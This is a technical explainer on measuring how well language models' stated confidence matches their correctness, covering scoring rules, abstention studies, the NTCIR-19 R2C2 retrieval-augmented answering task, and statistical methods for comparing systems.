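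| Chance of being right | *t* = 0 | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% sure should answer when the target is 0.75 and decline when it is 0.9.

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, and some school exams do it. Kalai and colleagues add the step of stating the penalty in the question. If the penalty is secret, models can't adapt to it, so a cautious model scores better when it is heavy and a bold one when it is light. If the penalty is stated, a single model can in principle do best at every penalty level.

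Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how scoring affects a developer's choices. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. They also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who follows the leaderboard would reject it. When the prompt included the scoring rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 0, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining, because declining has no benefit there.

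Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. They would have done better by declining every question.

Sakai and colleagues object that this kind of scoring ignores the degree of uncertainty. With a target of 0.75, a system that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure both answer and get the same points. The objection is correct for any single target, but using several targets recovers some of the missing detail. If a system answers at 0.75 and declines at 0.9, its confidence lies between the two.

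### From thresholds to the Brier score

If a system reports a confidence score, an evaluator can work out how it would perform at every confidence target without asking it again. Averaging these results gives the Brier score.

We multiply all the points by 1 − *t* so that high targets don't dominate the average. Using a right answer then earns 1 − *t* points, and using a wrong one loses *t*. A program uses an answer when its reported confidence *q* is above *t*, so it can make a bad decision either by using a wrong answer or by declining a right one, which forgoes 1 − *t* points.

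If the answer is right, the program wrongly declines it at every threshold from *q* to 1. The average cost over all thresholds is the integral of 1 − *t* over that range,

(1 − *q*)²/2.

If the answer is wrong, the program wrongly uses it at every threshold from 0 to *q*, and the integral of *t* over that range is

*q*²/2.

When every threshold counts equally, the average cost of bad decisions about an answer is half the squared difference between its confidence and its correctness label, whether the answer is correct or incorrect. Averaged over all answers, this cost is half the Brier score.

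The table gives this breakdown for three systems from Sakai's first nine-question example. Y is less confident than X in one right answer (0.7 instead of 0.8), and Z is more confident than X in one wrong answer (0.6 instead of 0.4).

| Threshold | Cost per answer, X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.222 |
| 0.75 | 0.111 | 0.139 | 0.111 |
| 0.90 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
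| Average over all thresholds | 0.093 | 0.096 | 0.104 |

Z has the worst average, but its extra confidence does harm only at thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6. A user with a threshold of 0.75 should prefer Z to Y. The Brier score suits an evaluator who does not know how people will use the answers, or who expects many uses with different costs. An evaluator who knows the threshold can calculate the cost at that threshold instead.

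Damani and colleagues trained with a reward equal to the correctness label minus the squared error. The same integrals give exactly half of that reward if we average the points earned instead of the loss from bad decisions. Training on this reward therefore prepares a model for a user whose threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

### Making one kind of error count more

An evaluator who expects mostly high-risk uses can give high thresholds more weight. If *w*(*t*) is the weight on threshold *t*, the expected cost of reporting *q* changes with *q* at the rate

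(*q* − *p*) × *w*(*q*).

This is negative below *p* and positive above it, so an honest report is still the best one if the weights are positive throughout. If all the weight is on one threshold, as with a single confidence target, any report on the correct side of the threshold does equally well. The rule is then proper but not strictly proper, which is Sakai and colleagues' objection in mathematical form.

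With *w*(*t*) = 2*t*, for example, the penalties are

right answer: 1/3 − *q*² + 2*q*³/3,

wrong answer: 2*q*³/3.

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. Compared with honestly reporting 0.6, reporting 0.9 adds 0.072 to the expected penalty, twice the 0.036 added by reporting 0.3. Half the Brier score would add 0.045 in both cases. The honest report still has the lowest expected penalty. Using 2(1 − *t*) as the weight would instead penalise the understatement more than the exaggeration.

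Doubling the Brier penalty on wrong answers breaks the rule, because a system with confidence *p* then gets its best expected score by reporting *p*/(2 − *p*) instead of *p*. A system that is 75% sure, for example, scores best by reporting 60%. Class weighting caused the same distortion in the trained predictor described earlier.

The weighted version of HMR, which Sakai gives in a footnote, is

(*β*² + 1) R_O R_U / (*β*² R_O + R_U),

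where *β* is how many times as important underconfidence is as overconfidence. System X has an R_O of 0.500 and an R_U of 0.629.

| Weight | HMR for system X |
|---|---|
| Underconfidence counts half (*β* = 0.5) | 0.521 |
| Both count equally (*β* = 1) | 0.557 |
| Underconfidence counts double (*β* = 2) | 0.598 |

X does better when underconfidence matters more, since its R_U is the higher of its two rewards. The result always lies between the two, and *β* sets how close it is to each.

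The weight *β* does not correspond to a penalty per mistake. It weighs two averages, each taken over a group whose size depends on accuracy, so a user who loses 3 points for each wrong answer cannot set *β* from that penalty alone. The weight also does not remove the incentive to exaggerate. In the earlier test, 50 answers are 90% likely to be right and 50 are 60% likely. Reporting 1 and 0 instead of the honest 0.9 and 0.6 raises weighted HMR from 0.383 to 0.750 when *β* is 0.5, and from 0.620 to 0.632 when *β* is 2. A weighted proper rule is safer when the penalties are unequal.

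### Do models act on their stated confidence?

In the methods described so far, a program applies the threshold. In a confidence-target test, the model itself must decide whether to answer, and it may decide badly even when its confidence scores are good.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one incurred a stated penalty, and "ABSTAIN" earned 0. The penalty ranged up to 100 points. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (a graduate-level science test) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). A model should answer only if it is at least 91% sure when the penalty is 10, and at least 99% sure when the penalty is 100.

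The models kept answering nearly everything, and their stated confidence stayed about the same. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

The table shows results for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Wang and colleagues divide the points by 1 plus the penalty, which is the same as multiplying by 1 − *t*. The last column shows what each model would have earned if a program had applied the correct threshold to its stated confidence.

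| Model | Mean confidence | Decisions that fit its confidence | Points, model decides | Points, program decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 0.76 | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 0.94 | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The program did better for all ten models, so their confidence contained information that they failed to use. But the results in the last column, and those for the other six models, are all below zero, which is the score for declining every question. The stated confidence was much too high on these questions, with ECEs between 0.47 and 0.85, and no threshold rule works well when confidence is this inaccurate.

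The third column can mislead for the same reason. Agreement between a model's confidence and its decisions is useful only if the confidence is accurate. Qwen3-Next's decisions matched its confidence more often than those of the other three models in the table, largely because answering is consistent with a claim of near certainty. But it also lost the most points of the four.

Kalai and colleagues reported more favourable results in 2026, with their four models declining more often as the target rose. Those models were stronger than most of Wang's, and the scoring in their prompts gave credit for declining instead of penalising mistakes. In theory the two schemes are equivalent, since giving 1 point for a right answer, *t* for declining and 0 for a mistake just shifts and stretches the penalty scale. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also argues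 that confidence affects what models do. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' results if a model declines the questions it is least sure about but keeps roughly the same cut-off whatever the stakes.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the form of the incentive matters. Its prompt asks for a confidence score, announces payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", and adds five principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence". With these payoffs, a model should answer if it is more than 70% sure. If it declines, the researchers ask for its best guess anyway, to check whether it declined the right questions.

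The table gives results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. For the third row, the researchers ranked answers by stated confidence and kept the same share of them as I-CALM did. The last column applies the announced payoffs to each method's published results.

| Method | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
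| Plain question | 97% | 53.3% | −5 |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29% | 22.0% | 45 |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 56% | 32.3% | 37 |
| I-CALM | 56% | 35.5% | 34 |
| Decline everything | 0% | – | 40 |

I-CALM did far better than asking plainly, withholding 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and only 19% of those that would have been right. But under its own announced payoffs, it did worse than declining every question, because the model still answered too many. These payoffs favour the 29% coverage in the second row, though Zong and colleagues consider it too low to be practical.

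On this model, a simple cut-off on stated confidence also beat I-CALM, which scored 8% lower on how well declining separated wrong answers from right ones. I-CALM scored 16% higher than the cut-off with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 78% higher with Llama 3 8B, an older model. Zong and colleagues report the average of these three results, a 28.7% improvement, most of which comes from Llama.

They also tried extreme payoffs on GPT-5 mini. Raising the penalty for a mistake from 1 to 100 left the error rate among its answers at about 42%, although the model should then have answered only when it was more than 99% sure. Raising the reward for declining from 0.4 to 40 cut the error rate to 28.5%. With declining worth 40 points and a right answer worth 1, the model should always have declined, but it still gave 68% of the right answers it could give. It seems to have responded to the encouragement to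 decline without working out the expected points.

Training might get a model to follow a confidence target where prompting does not. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) sets out to train one model to follow any target in its prompt, using Kalai and colleagues' penalties as the reward. An earlier attempt failed, and its developers blamed noise from sampling targets across the whole range during training. Other researchers have argued that one model lacks the capacity to suit every attitude to risk. Until a model has been shown to follow its target, it is safer to collect a confidence score and have a program apply the threshold.

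### Separating belief in wrong answers from "I don't know"

A single confidence score does not show how the remaining probability is divided between wrong answers and "I don't know". Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, compares two models that both give 40% to the right option in a multiple-choice question. The first puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", while the second puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know". Both get the same accuracy score because the right option has the highest probability in each case.

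Burns's Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) separates them. If *p_c* is the probability on the right option, *P_W* the total on wrong options and *p_IDK* the probability on "I don't know", then

DCS = (*p_c* − *P_W*) × (1 − *p_IDK*).

The first model scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.19, and the second scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = 0.12. Scores range from −1 for certainty in a wrong option to 1 for certainty in the right one, and a pure "I don't know" scores 0.

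An evaluator can also multiply *p_c* and *P_W* by separate weights, *l_c* and *l_w*. Answering with full confidence is then worthwhile when the probability of being correct is above *l_w*/(*l_c* + *l_w*), so weights of 1 and 3 reproduce the 0.75 target. Burns's formal definition requires *l_c* to be at least as large as *l_w*, which would rule out any threshold above 0.5, but the worked examples do not meet this restriction.

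DCS is deliberately not a proper scoring rule. Burns argues that a factual question has a fixed answer, so it makes no sense to ask how often each option is right, and that the aim should be trustworthy behaviour. But a model can be unsure of a fixed fact. It might think one option is 60% likely to be right and another 40%, and DCS would then reward it for hiding its uncertainty.

| Probabilities the model reports | Expected DCS |
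|---|---|
| 60% and 40% on the two options (honest) | 0.04 |
| 60% on the likelier option, 40% on "I don't know" | 0.07 |
| 100% on the likelier option | 0.20 |

Moving the 40% to "I don't know" helps a little, as Burns intended, but claiming certainty helps much more.

Burns tested six models, the largest with about 8 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks. On half of the benchmarks, every model had a negative DCS. The highest score was 0.19, for Llama 3.1 8B on a broad knowledge test where its accuracy was 68%. Burns sees the negative scores as signs of a tendency to hallucinate, but the score also depends on the number of options. Even a model that spreads its probability evenly, and so is not confident in any option, gets 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50 when there are four options, though it would get 0 with two.

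The score also requires a probability for every option, including "I don't know", so it cannot be used to grade a system that returns one free-text answer with one confidence score.

### What declining does to the other measures

HMR, ECE and the Brier score cover only the answers a system gives. When it declines some questions, the set of scored answers changes, so all three measures can change even if the confidence scores stay the same.

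Suppose the test has 50 questions that the system is 90% likely to answer correctly and 50 that it is 60% likely to answer correctly, and its confidence scores match these probabilities. The system then declines to answer the second 50.

| | Answers all 100 | Declines the 50 less certain ones |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 50% |
| Accuracy among answers given | 75% | 90% |
| Right answers given | 75 | 45 |
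| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.090 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| HMR | 0.474 | 0.180 |
| Points with a target of 0.5 | 50 | 40 |
| Points with a target of 0.75 | 0 | 30 |
| Points with a target of 0.9 | −150 | 0 |

The system has only removed the questions that made its confidence scores vary. This greatly improves its Brier score and makes its HMR and AUROC much worse, although the system has become neither much better nor much worse at judging its answers. Whether declining was wise depends on the penalty for a mistake. By declining, the system loses 10 points with a target of 0.5 and gains 30 with a target of 0.75.

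An evaluator should always report coverage, the share of questions the system answered, along with its accuracy on those questions and the share of all questions it answered correctly. Accuracy on answered questions is not enough by itself, because a system can raise it by answering only the easiest questions.

An evaluator can compare confidence scores fairly only by scoring every system on the same questions. Asking for a best guess after each refusal, as Zong and colleagues do, makes this possible, provided the evaluator also reports the results for voluntary answers and forced guesses separately. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) instead counts each refusal as a random guess, which works only when the chance of guessing correctly is known.

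If forced guesses are unavailable, the evaluator can compare systems at equal coverage by removing each system's least confident answers until all have answered the same share of the questions. Plotting accuracy against coverage shows this comparison at every level of coverage, so readers can choose the level that suits how they weigh wrong answers against unanswered questions.

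## Comparing real systems

A fair comparison between systems needs the same questions, grader and confidence scale for all of them. R2C2, short for "RAG Responses: Confident and Correct?", was designed to provide all three. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a document collection for relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them.

R2C2 is one of 14 tasks in the 19th round of NTCIR, a series of shared evaluations run from Japan's National Institute of Informatics. The round ends with a conference in Tokyo on December 8–10, 2026. As of December 5, the organisers had not yet released their overview of the results. The results below come from *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task*, a paper by one participating team that gives the team's own scores and a few facts about the other entries.

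### How R2C2 works

Sakai and colleagues proposed the task because RAG systems are spreading quickly and existing studies did not evaluate the systems' modesty. They wrote new questions, since models may have seen published ones during training. The questions are all about films, partly because film facts suit questions that combine several pieces of information, and partly because some of the organisers consider themselves film nerds. Each question has a single answer. The organisers left out those with a false premise, because the right response is a kind of refusal, which needs separate grading rules.

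The collection contains 332,378 documents from Wikipedia and 219,285 from Wookieepedia, a Star Wars encyclopedia. The organisers cut them into about 1.1 million overlapping passages, which teams could use as they were or replace with their own.

The task has two stages. In the retrieval stage, a team submits up to 20 ranked passages for each question. The organisers share these lists with everyone, so a team that is good at writing answers can use passages found by a team that is good at searching. In the answering stage, a system submits an answer, a whole-number confidence score from 0 to 100, and up to ten one-sentence claims, each linked to a passage.

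Tao and colleagues illustrate the grading with the question about the actor who later played Captain America. A system answers "Anthony Mackie" with a confidence of 90 and gives five claims. One of them names a star called "Harvey Janet", a misreading of a cast list that includes Laurence Harvey and Janet Leigh. A language model compares each claim with its passage and rejects this one. Another model reads the question, the answer and the four remaining claims, which it assumes are true, and decides whether the answer is right and which claims helped. Two of the five original claims helped, so the share of useful claims is 2/5. People can correct the models' decisions. Accuracy, R_O, R_U and HMR can then be calculated from the labels and confidence scores without further judgment.

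Sakai and colleagues have doubts about using models as judges. They ask why a model good enough to grade the answers should not be used to answer the questions. They also note that models are easy to fool and tend to favour text written by other models. The organisers respond by splitting the grading into small steps. They consider models "still too dumb" for complex assessments but fairly trustworthy on simple, clearly defined ones, such as whether a short passage supports a claim. They concede that this approach needs to be tested experimentally and that they do not know how much human correction it will need.

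The approach could fail on questions that involve counting. On one such question, BITEM's system answered 8 and 18 in different attempts, and the right answer was 18. Every claim behind the lower count was true, but the list was incomplete. A judge that assumes the claims are true could easily accept 8. A reference answer would prevent this, and BITEM's paper refers to one for each question it discusses.

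### Results so far

Teams submitted 25 sets of answers, called runs, and the organisers scored them on 64 questions. BITEM's best official run on HMR came 13th with 0.49, just below the 0.50 that a constant confidence score gets. At least 13 of the 25 runs therefore scored below this baseline, including one that BITEM accidentally submitted twice.

The organisers expected RAG systems to be overconfident often and underconfident at times. The answer for BITEM's runs depends on the meaning of "overconfident".

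| BITEM run | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overall gap (points) | Mean confidence on wrong answers | Rank on accuracy | Rank on HMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 90.6% | 81.3% | −9.4 | 84% | 7 | 19 |
| Most confident | 92.2% | 83.3% | −8.9 | 65% | 6 | 13 |
| Summed agreement | 89.1% | 96.4% | +7.4 | 75% | 8 | 16 |

All three runs were overconfident when judged by outcome, with an average confidence of at least 65% on their mistakes, but their overall calibration showed that two were underconfident.

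The "summed agreement" run shows how a reasonable-looking rule can inflate confidence. The system attempted each question several times, and the run added up the confidence scores of matching answers, with a cap of 100. But it also counted attempts that the system's evidence check had rejected. On one question, a right answer and a wrong answer each had an accepted attempt at 100. The wrong answer was chosen because it also had a rejected attempt at 77.1.

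Sharing passages helped locate the source of some errors. Sixteen of the 25 runs used BITEM's passages, including 12 runs from other teams. On three of the five questions that BITEM's most accurate official run got wrong, another team answered correctly using only those passages. BITEM's search had therefore found what was needed for those three questions, and the mistake came when its system wrote the answer.

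One grading decision can also affect many runs at once. On the Hannibal Lecter question, the grader accepted answers that named only the liver or only the Chianti, but rejected all ten that named only the fava beans. If those ten answers were confident, grading this question more strictly or more loosely could noticeably change R_O for a large share of the runs.

### Variants discussed at BREV-RAG

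BREV-RAG, a workshop on evaluating RAG systems, took place in December 2025, while R2C2 was still in preparation. In their report on the workshop, Sakai and colleagues describe several possible variants of the task.

One test is to add a remark such as "There might not be a correct answer in the corpus" to each question and see how the system's confidence changes. A good system would become less confident mainly in its wrong answers. HMR alone would not show whether this had happened, because lowering every score equally can also raise HMR.

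Another variant would have systems express confidence in words. An organiser replied that a system should probably still have an internal number to decide when to say "I don't know".

The group also discussed planting false passages to test whether a system relies on them over what its model learned in training. The correctness labels would then need a clear rule for answers that repeat a planted falsehood, since these match the passage but are factually wrong. R2C2 does not plant false passages, and systems are expected to rely on what they retrieve. It also stops after one answer, so it cannot detect a system that lowers its confidence only because a user asks, "Are you absolutely sure?"

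Participants wondered whether an answer should get a higher confidence score if two separate sets of claims support it. The organisers let the teams decide. BITEM's single-pass run suggests that simply counting evidence can lead to underconfidence. Its confidence scores were based on the number of passages with a verified claim, yet 12 of its 13 answers with a score below 50 were right.

### Can a prompt raise HMR without improving the scores?

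The personality study by Chen and colleagues makes it possible to test this. Its five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3) are now old, so the results are better evidence about how HMR behaves than about current systems.

The models rated how relevant passages were to search queries on a scale from 0 to 3. The three collections held 15,523 rated passages, and a rating counted as right only if it matched the human one exactly. In a separate request, the researchers showed the model its rating and asked for its confidence from 0 to 100. They did this with no persona and with ten personas, each high or low on one of five personality traits. Three of the models used two versions of the rating prompt, which made 24 combinations of model, prompt and collection. Without a persona, HMR ranged from 0.14 to 0.46 across these combinations, while a constant score gets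 0.50.

Giving the model a persona with low conscientiousness, by telling it to be casual and unhurried, raised both R_O and HMR in all 24 combinations. Chen and colleagues' figures do not support their claim that this persona gave the best balance in every test case. With GPT-4o, for example, a highly neurotic persona had a higher HMR on all three collections.

The table shows results from one collection, TREC Deep Learning 2020, with the simpler rating prompt. The last column estimates what HMR would have been without the persona if every confidence score had been shifted by the same amount. That amount is chosen so that the midpoint between mean confidence on right ratings and mean confidence on wrong ratings matches the midpoint with the persona.

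| Model | No persona: R_O, R_U, HMR | Low conscientiousness: R_O, R_U, HMR | No persona, all scores shifted: HMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.115, 0.974, 0.206 | 0.200, 0.953, 0.330 | 0.284 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.226, 0.947, 0.365 | 0.324, 0.911, 0.478 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.266, 0.946, 0.415 | 0.320, 0.925, 0.475 | 0.455 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.136, 0.960, 0.238 | 0.154, 0.955, 0.266 | 0.255 |
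| Llama 3 8B | 0.458, 0.302, 0.364 | 0.578, 0.431, 0.494 | 0.366 |

For the first four models, subtracting between 0.01 and 0.07 from every score would have produced almost two-thirds of the improvement without using a persona or improving the models' judgment.

Lower confidence alone does not explain the rest of the persona's effect. GPT-4o's gap between mean confidence on right and wrong ratings grew from 0.089 to 0.153. Subtracting a constant from every score would have left that gap unchanged, and pulling every score towards 0.5 would have narrowed it. Across all three collections and both prompts, the gap widened in 15 of the 18 combinations that involved these four models.

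The wider gap does not prove that the models became better at spotting their mistakes. The persona also changed the ratings, so the two groups of answers were different. Spreading out scores that were bunched near 100 can widen the gap without adding information. AUROC would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study does not report it.

Without a persona, Llama 3 8B was far more confident in its wrong ratings (0.54) than in its right ones (0.30). The persona changed these figures to 0.42 and 0.43 respectively, so confidence was no longer misleading, but it still barely distinguished right ratings from wrong ones. The resulting HMR of 0.494 is about what a constant score near 0.5 would get.

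The clearest warning comes from GPT-4o-mini with the highly neurotic persona on another collection, LLMJudge.

| GPT-4o-mini on LLMJudge | Mean confidence on right ratings | Mean confidence on wrong ratings | HMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.867 | 0.760 | 0.376 |
| High neuroticism | 0.375 | 0.559 | 0.406 |

HMR rose even though the model became more confident in its wrong ratings than in its right ones. A user who trusted the higher scores would have done worse with the persona than without it. A prompt can therefore raise HMR by moving confidence towards 0.5, even when the scores become misleading.

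Another experiment in the study is less sensitive to the level of the scores, because it used a classifier that can rescale or even reverse them. Chen and colleagues trained the classifier to predict human ratings on a fourth collection, using the ratings and confidence scores from all eleven conditions. For GPT-4o-mini with the simpler prompt, the classifier's agreement with the human raters was 0.364 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, and 0.321 without the confidence scores. This is better evidence that the scores contained useful information, but it does not show which persona was best.

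### How many wrong answers a comparison needs

Even an honest difference in HMR may be luck. Suppose a system gets 95% of 200 questions right, and its confidence scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 within each group. R_O rests on ten wrong answers and R_U on 190 right ones. The standard error, which measures how much a result would typically vary between samples of questions, is

R_O: 0.3/√10 ≈ 0.095,

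R_U: 0.3/√190 ≈ 0.022.

The table shows how this changes with accuracy on a test of 200 questions.

| Accuracy | Wrong answers | Standard error of R_O | Standard error of R_U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 80% | 40 | 0.047 | 0.024 |
| 95% | 10 | 0.095 | 0.022 |
| 99% | 2 | 0.212 | 0.021 |

Most of the uncertainty in R_O, which is usually the lower of the two rewards for an accurate system, carries over to HMR. If the 95%-accurate system has an R_O of 0.40 and an R_U of 0.85, its HMR is 0.54, with a standard error of about 0.09 and a rough 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.72. Reducing the standard error of R_O to 0.03 would take 100 wrong answers, or about 2,000 questions at this accuracy.

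R2C2 has only 64 scored questions. After the task, the BITEM team built two more versions of its system, each of which answered 60 correctly by the team's own labels. R_O was 0.175 when the model stated its own confidence and 0.625 when confidence depended on how many attempts had independently reached the same answer. Each figure rests on only four wrong answers, so the large apparent improvement is uncertain. The second version gave only scores of 0, 50 and 100. If it had given 100 instead of 0 to one of its mistakes, R_O would have fallen to 0.375 and HMR from 0.70 to 0.51.

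Sakai and colleagues planned to choose the number of questions for R2C2 by estimating how much measures such as retrieval quality vary. That works for measures that average a score over every question, but for R_O the planner also needs to predict how many answers the best systems will get wrong.

A large number of graded answers can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Chen and colleagues used thousands of passages per collection, but these belonged to only 21 to 25 search queries. If a model misinterprets a query, it may misjudge many of that query's passages with similar confidence. Evaluators should therefore estimate uncertainty using the query, not the passage, as the unit.

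### Paired resampling

HMR is not an average of scores for individual questions, so the usual formula for the standard error of a mean does not apply. Resampling, also called the bootstrap, avoids the need for a formula. To compare two systems, an evaluator can:

1. List each question with both systems' confidence scores and correctness labels.
2. Draw as many questions from the list as it contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
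3. Compute HMR for each system on this sample, and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this about 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If the range excludes zero, the difference is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of questions. The evaluator can do the same for accuracy, R_O and R_U.

Keeping the two systems' results for each question together matters because the same questions tend to mislead both. Suppose each system gives ten wrong answers, and its scores on them have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the two systems' scores are unrelated, the difference in R_O has a standard error of 0.134. If both systems missed the same ten questions and their scores on those have a correlation of 0.6, the standard error falls to 0.085.

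Resampling cannot make up for having too little data. With two wrong answers in 200, about 13% of the resamples contain no wrong answers, and R_O is set to 1 by convention in those cases. With so few mistakes, it is more informative to list each wrong answer with its confidence score.

Comparing many entries in a contest also risks finding false differences by chance. Twenty-five runs make 300 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about 15 false differences if all the runs were equally good. R2C2 uses a randomised Tukey HSD test, which accounts for the number of comparisons. The test repeatedly shuffles the results between runs within each question, and checks how often the largest difference between any two shuffled runs matches or exceeds the difference observed between the pair being tested.

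This test is demanding. One of BITEM's retrieval runs beat the other on 42 of 64 questions and lost on 15, but the difference on the main ranking measure was far from significant (p = 0.49). The same method could work for HMR if the evaluator shuffled each confidence score together with its label. Until someone does this for R2C2, small differences in rank deserve little weight.

None of these methods covers variation between repeated runs of the same system. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, and another group at BREV-RAG warned that evaluating a single run might be unreliable. Running each system several times on the same questions would show how much its results change.

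### When systems miss different questions

A less accurate system is also graded on a different set of mistakes. Suppose system A misses ten of 200 questions, and those ten all invite a common misconception. System B misses the same ten and 30 more about obscure facts. Both systems give a confidence of 0.7 to their wrong answers on those ten, and B gives 0.3 to its other wrong answers. Both have an R_U of 0.9.

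| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 80% |
| R_O on all its wrong answers | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| HMR | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| R_O on the ten questions both missed | 0.30 | 0.30 |

B has a much higher HMR than A, but it was no better at doubting its answers to the questions that misled both systems. B did better overall because it also failed questions on which it was easy to be unsure. B's overall R_O still describes B accurately, since it warned users about most of its mistakes, but it does not establish that B is a better judge of its own answers.

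An evaluator can separate these effects by sorting the questions into four groups: both right, both wrong, only A right and only B right. Comparing confidence within the first two groups keeps the questions and the labels the same. In the other two, confidence should be high for the system that was right and low for the one that was wrong.

Comparing systems on their shared mistakes leaves out the mistakes that only one system made and over-represents questions with a faulty reference answer, because good systems all appear to miss those. The set of shared mistakes can also be very small. BITEM's three official runs got six, five and seven questions wrong, and all three were right on the same 56, so all three missed between two and five of the same questions. These are enough to read one by one, but too few to rank the runs.

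Changes to a model's answers can affect HMR even if its way of reporting confidence stays the same. In the personality study, one version of the rating prompt told models to work through several steps, and the other asked directly for a rating. The later request for confidence was identical, and the settings minimised randomness, so a model should have given nearly the same confidence whenever it gave the same passage the same rating. Yet without a persona, HMR was lower with the step-by-step prompt in all nine comparisons, probably mostly because the ratings differed. For GPT-4o-mini on LLMJudge, it was 0.315 instead of 0.376.

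An evaluator can compare the confidence methods alone by applying them all to the same set of right and wrong answers, as in the earlier test of eight scores on Gemma 2. This approach does not suit comparing complete systems, because a system's own answers may be easier or harder for it to judge than another system's.

### What to report

A published comparison should include:

- the number of questions, right answers, wrong answers, refusals and discarded replies for each system
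- the source of the confidence scores, with the exact prompt and scale
- the grading method, and how often it agreed with people on a random sample
- accuracy, mean confidence, R_O, R_U and HMR, with AUROC and the Brier score
- the HMR of a constant 0.5, and the Brier score of a constant equal to the system's accuracy
- 95% ranges for each result and, from paired resampling, for differences between systems
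- results on the questions that all the compared systems got right and those that all of them missed
- whether anyone tuned the confidence scores on the test questions
- a file with every question, answer, confidence score and correctness label, so that readers can calculate other measures themselves
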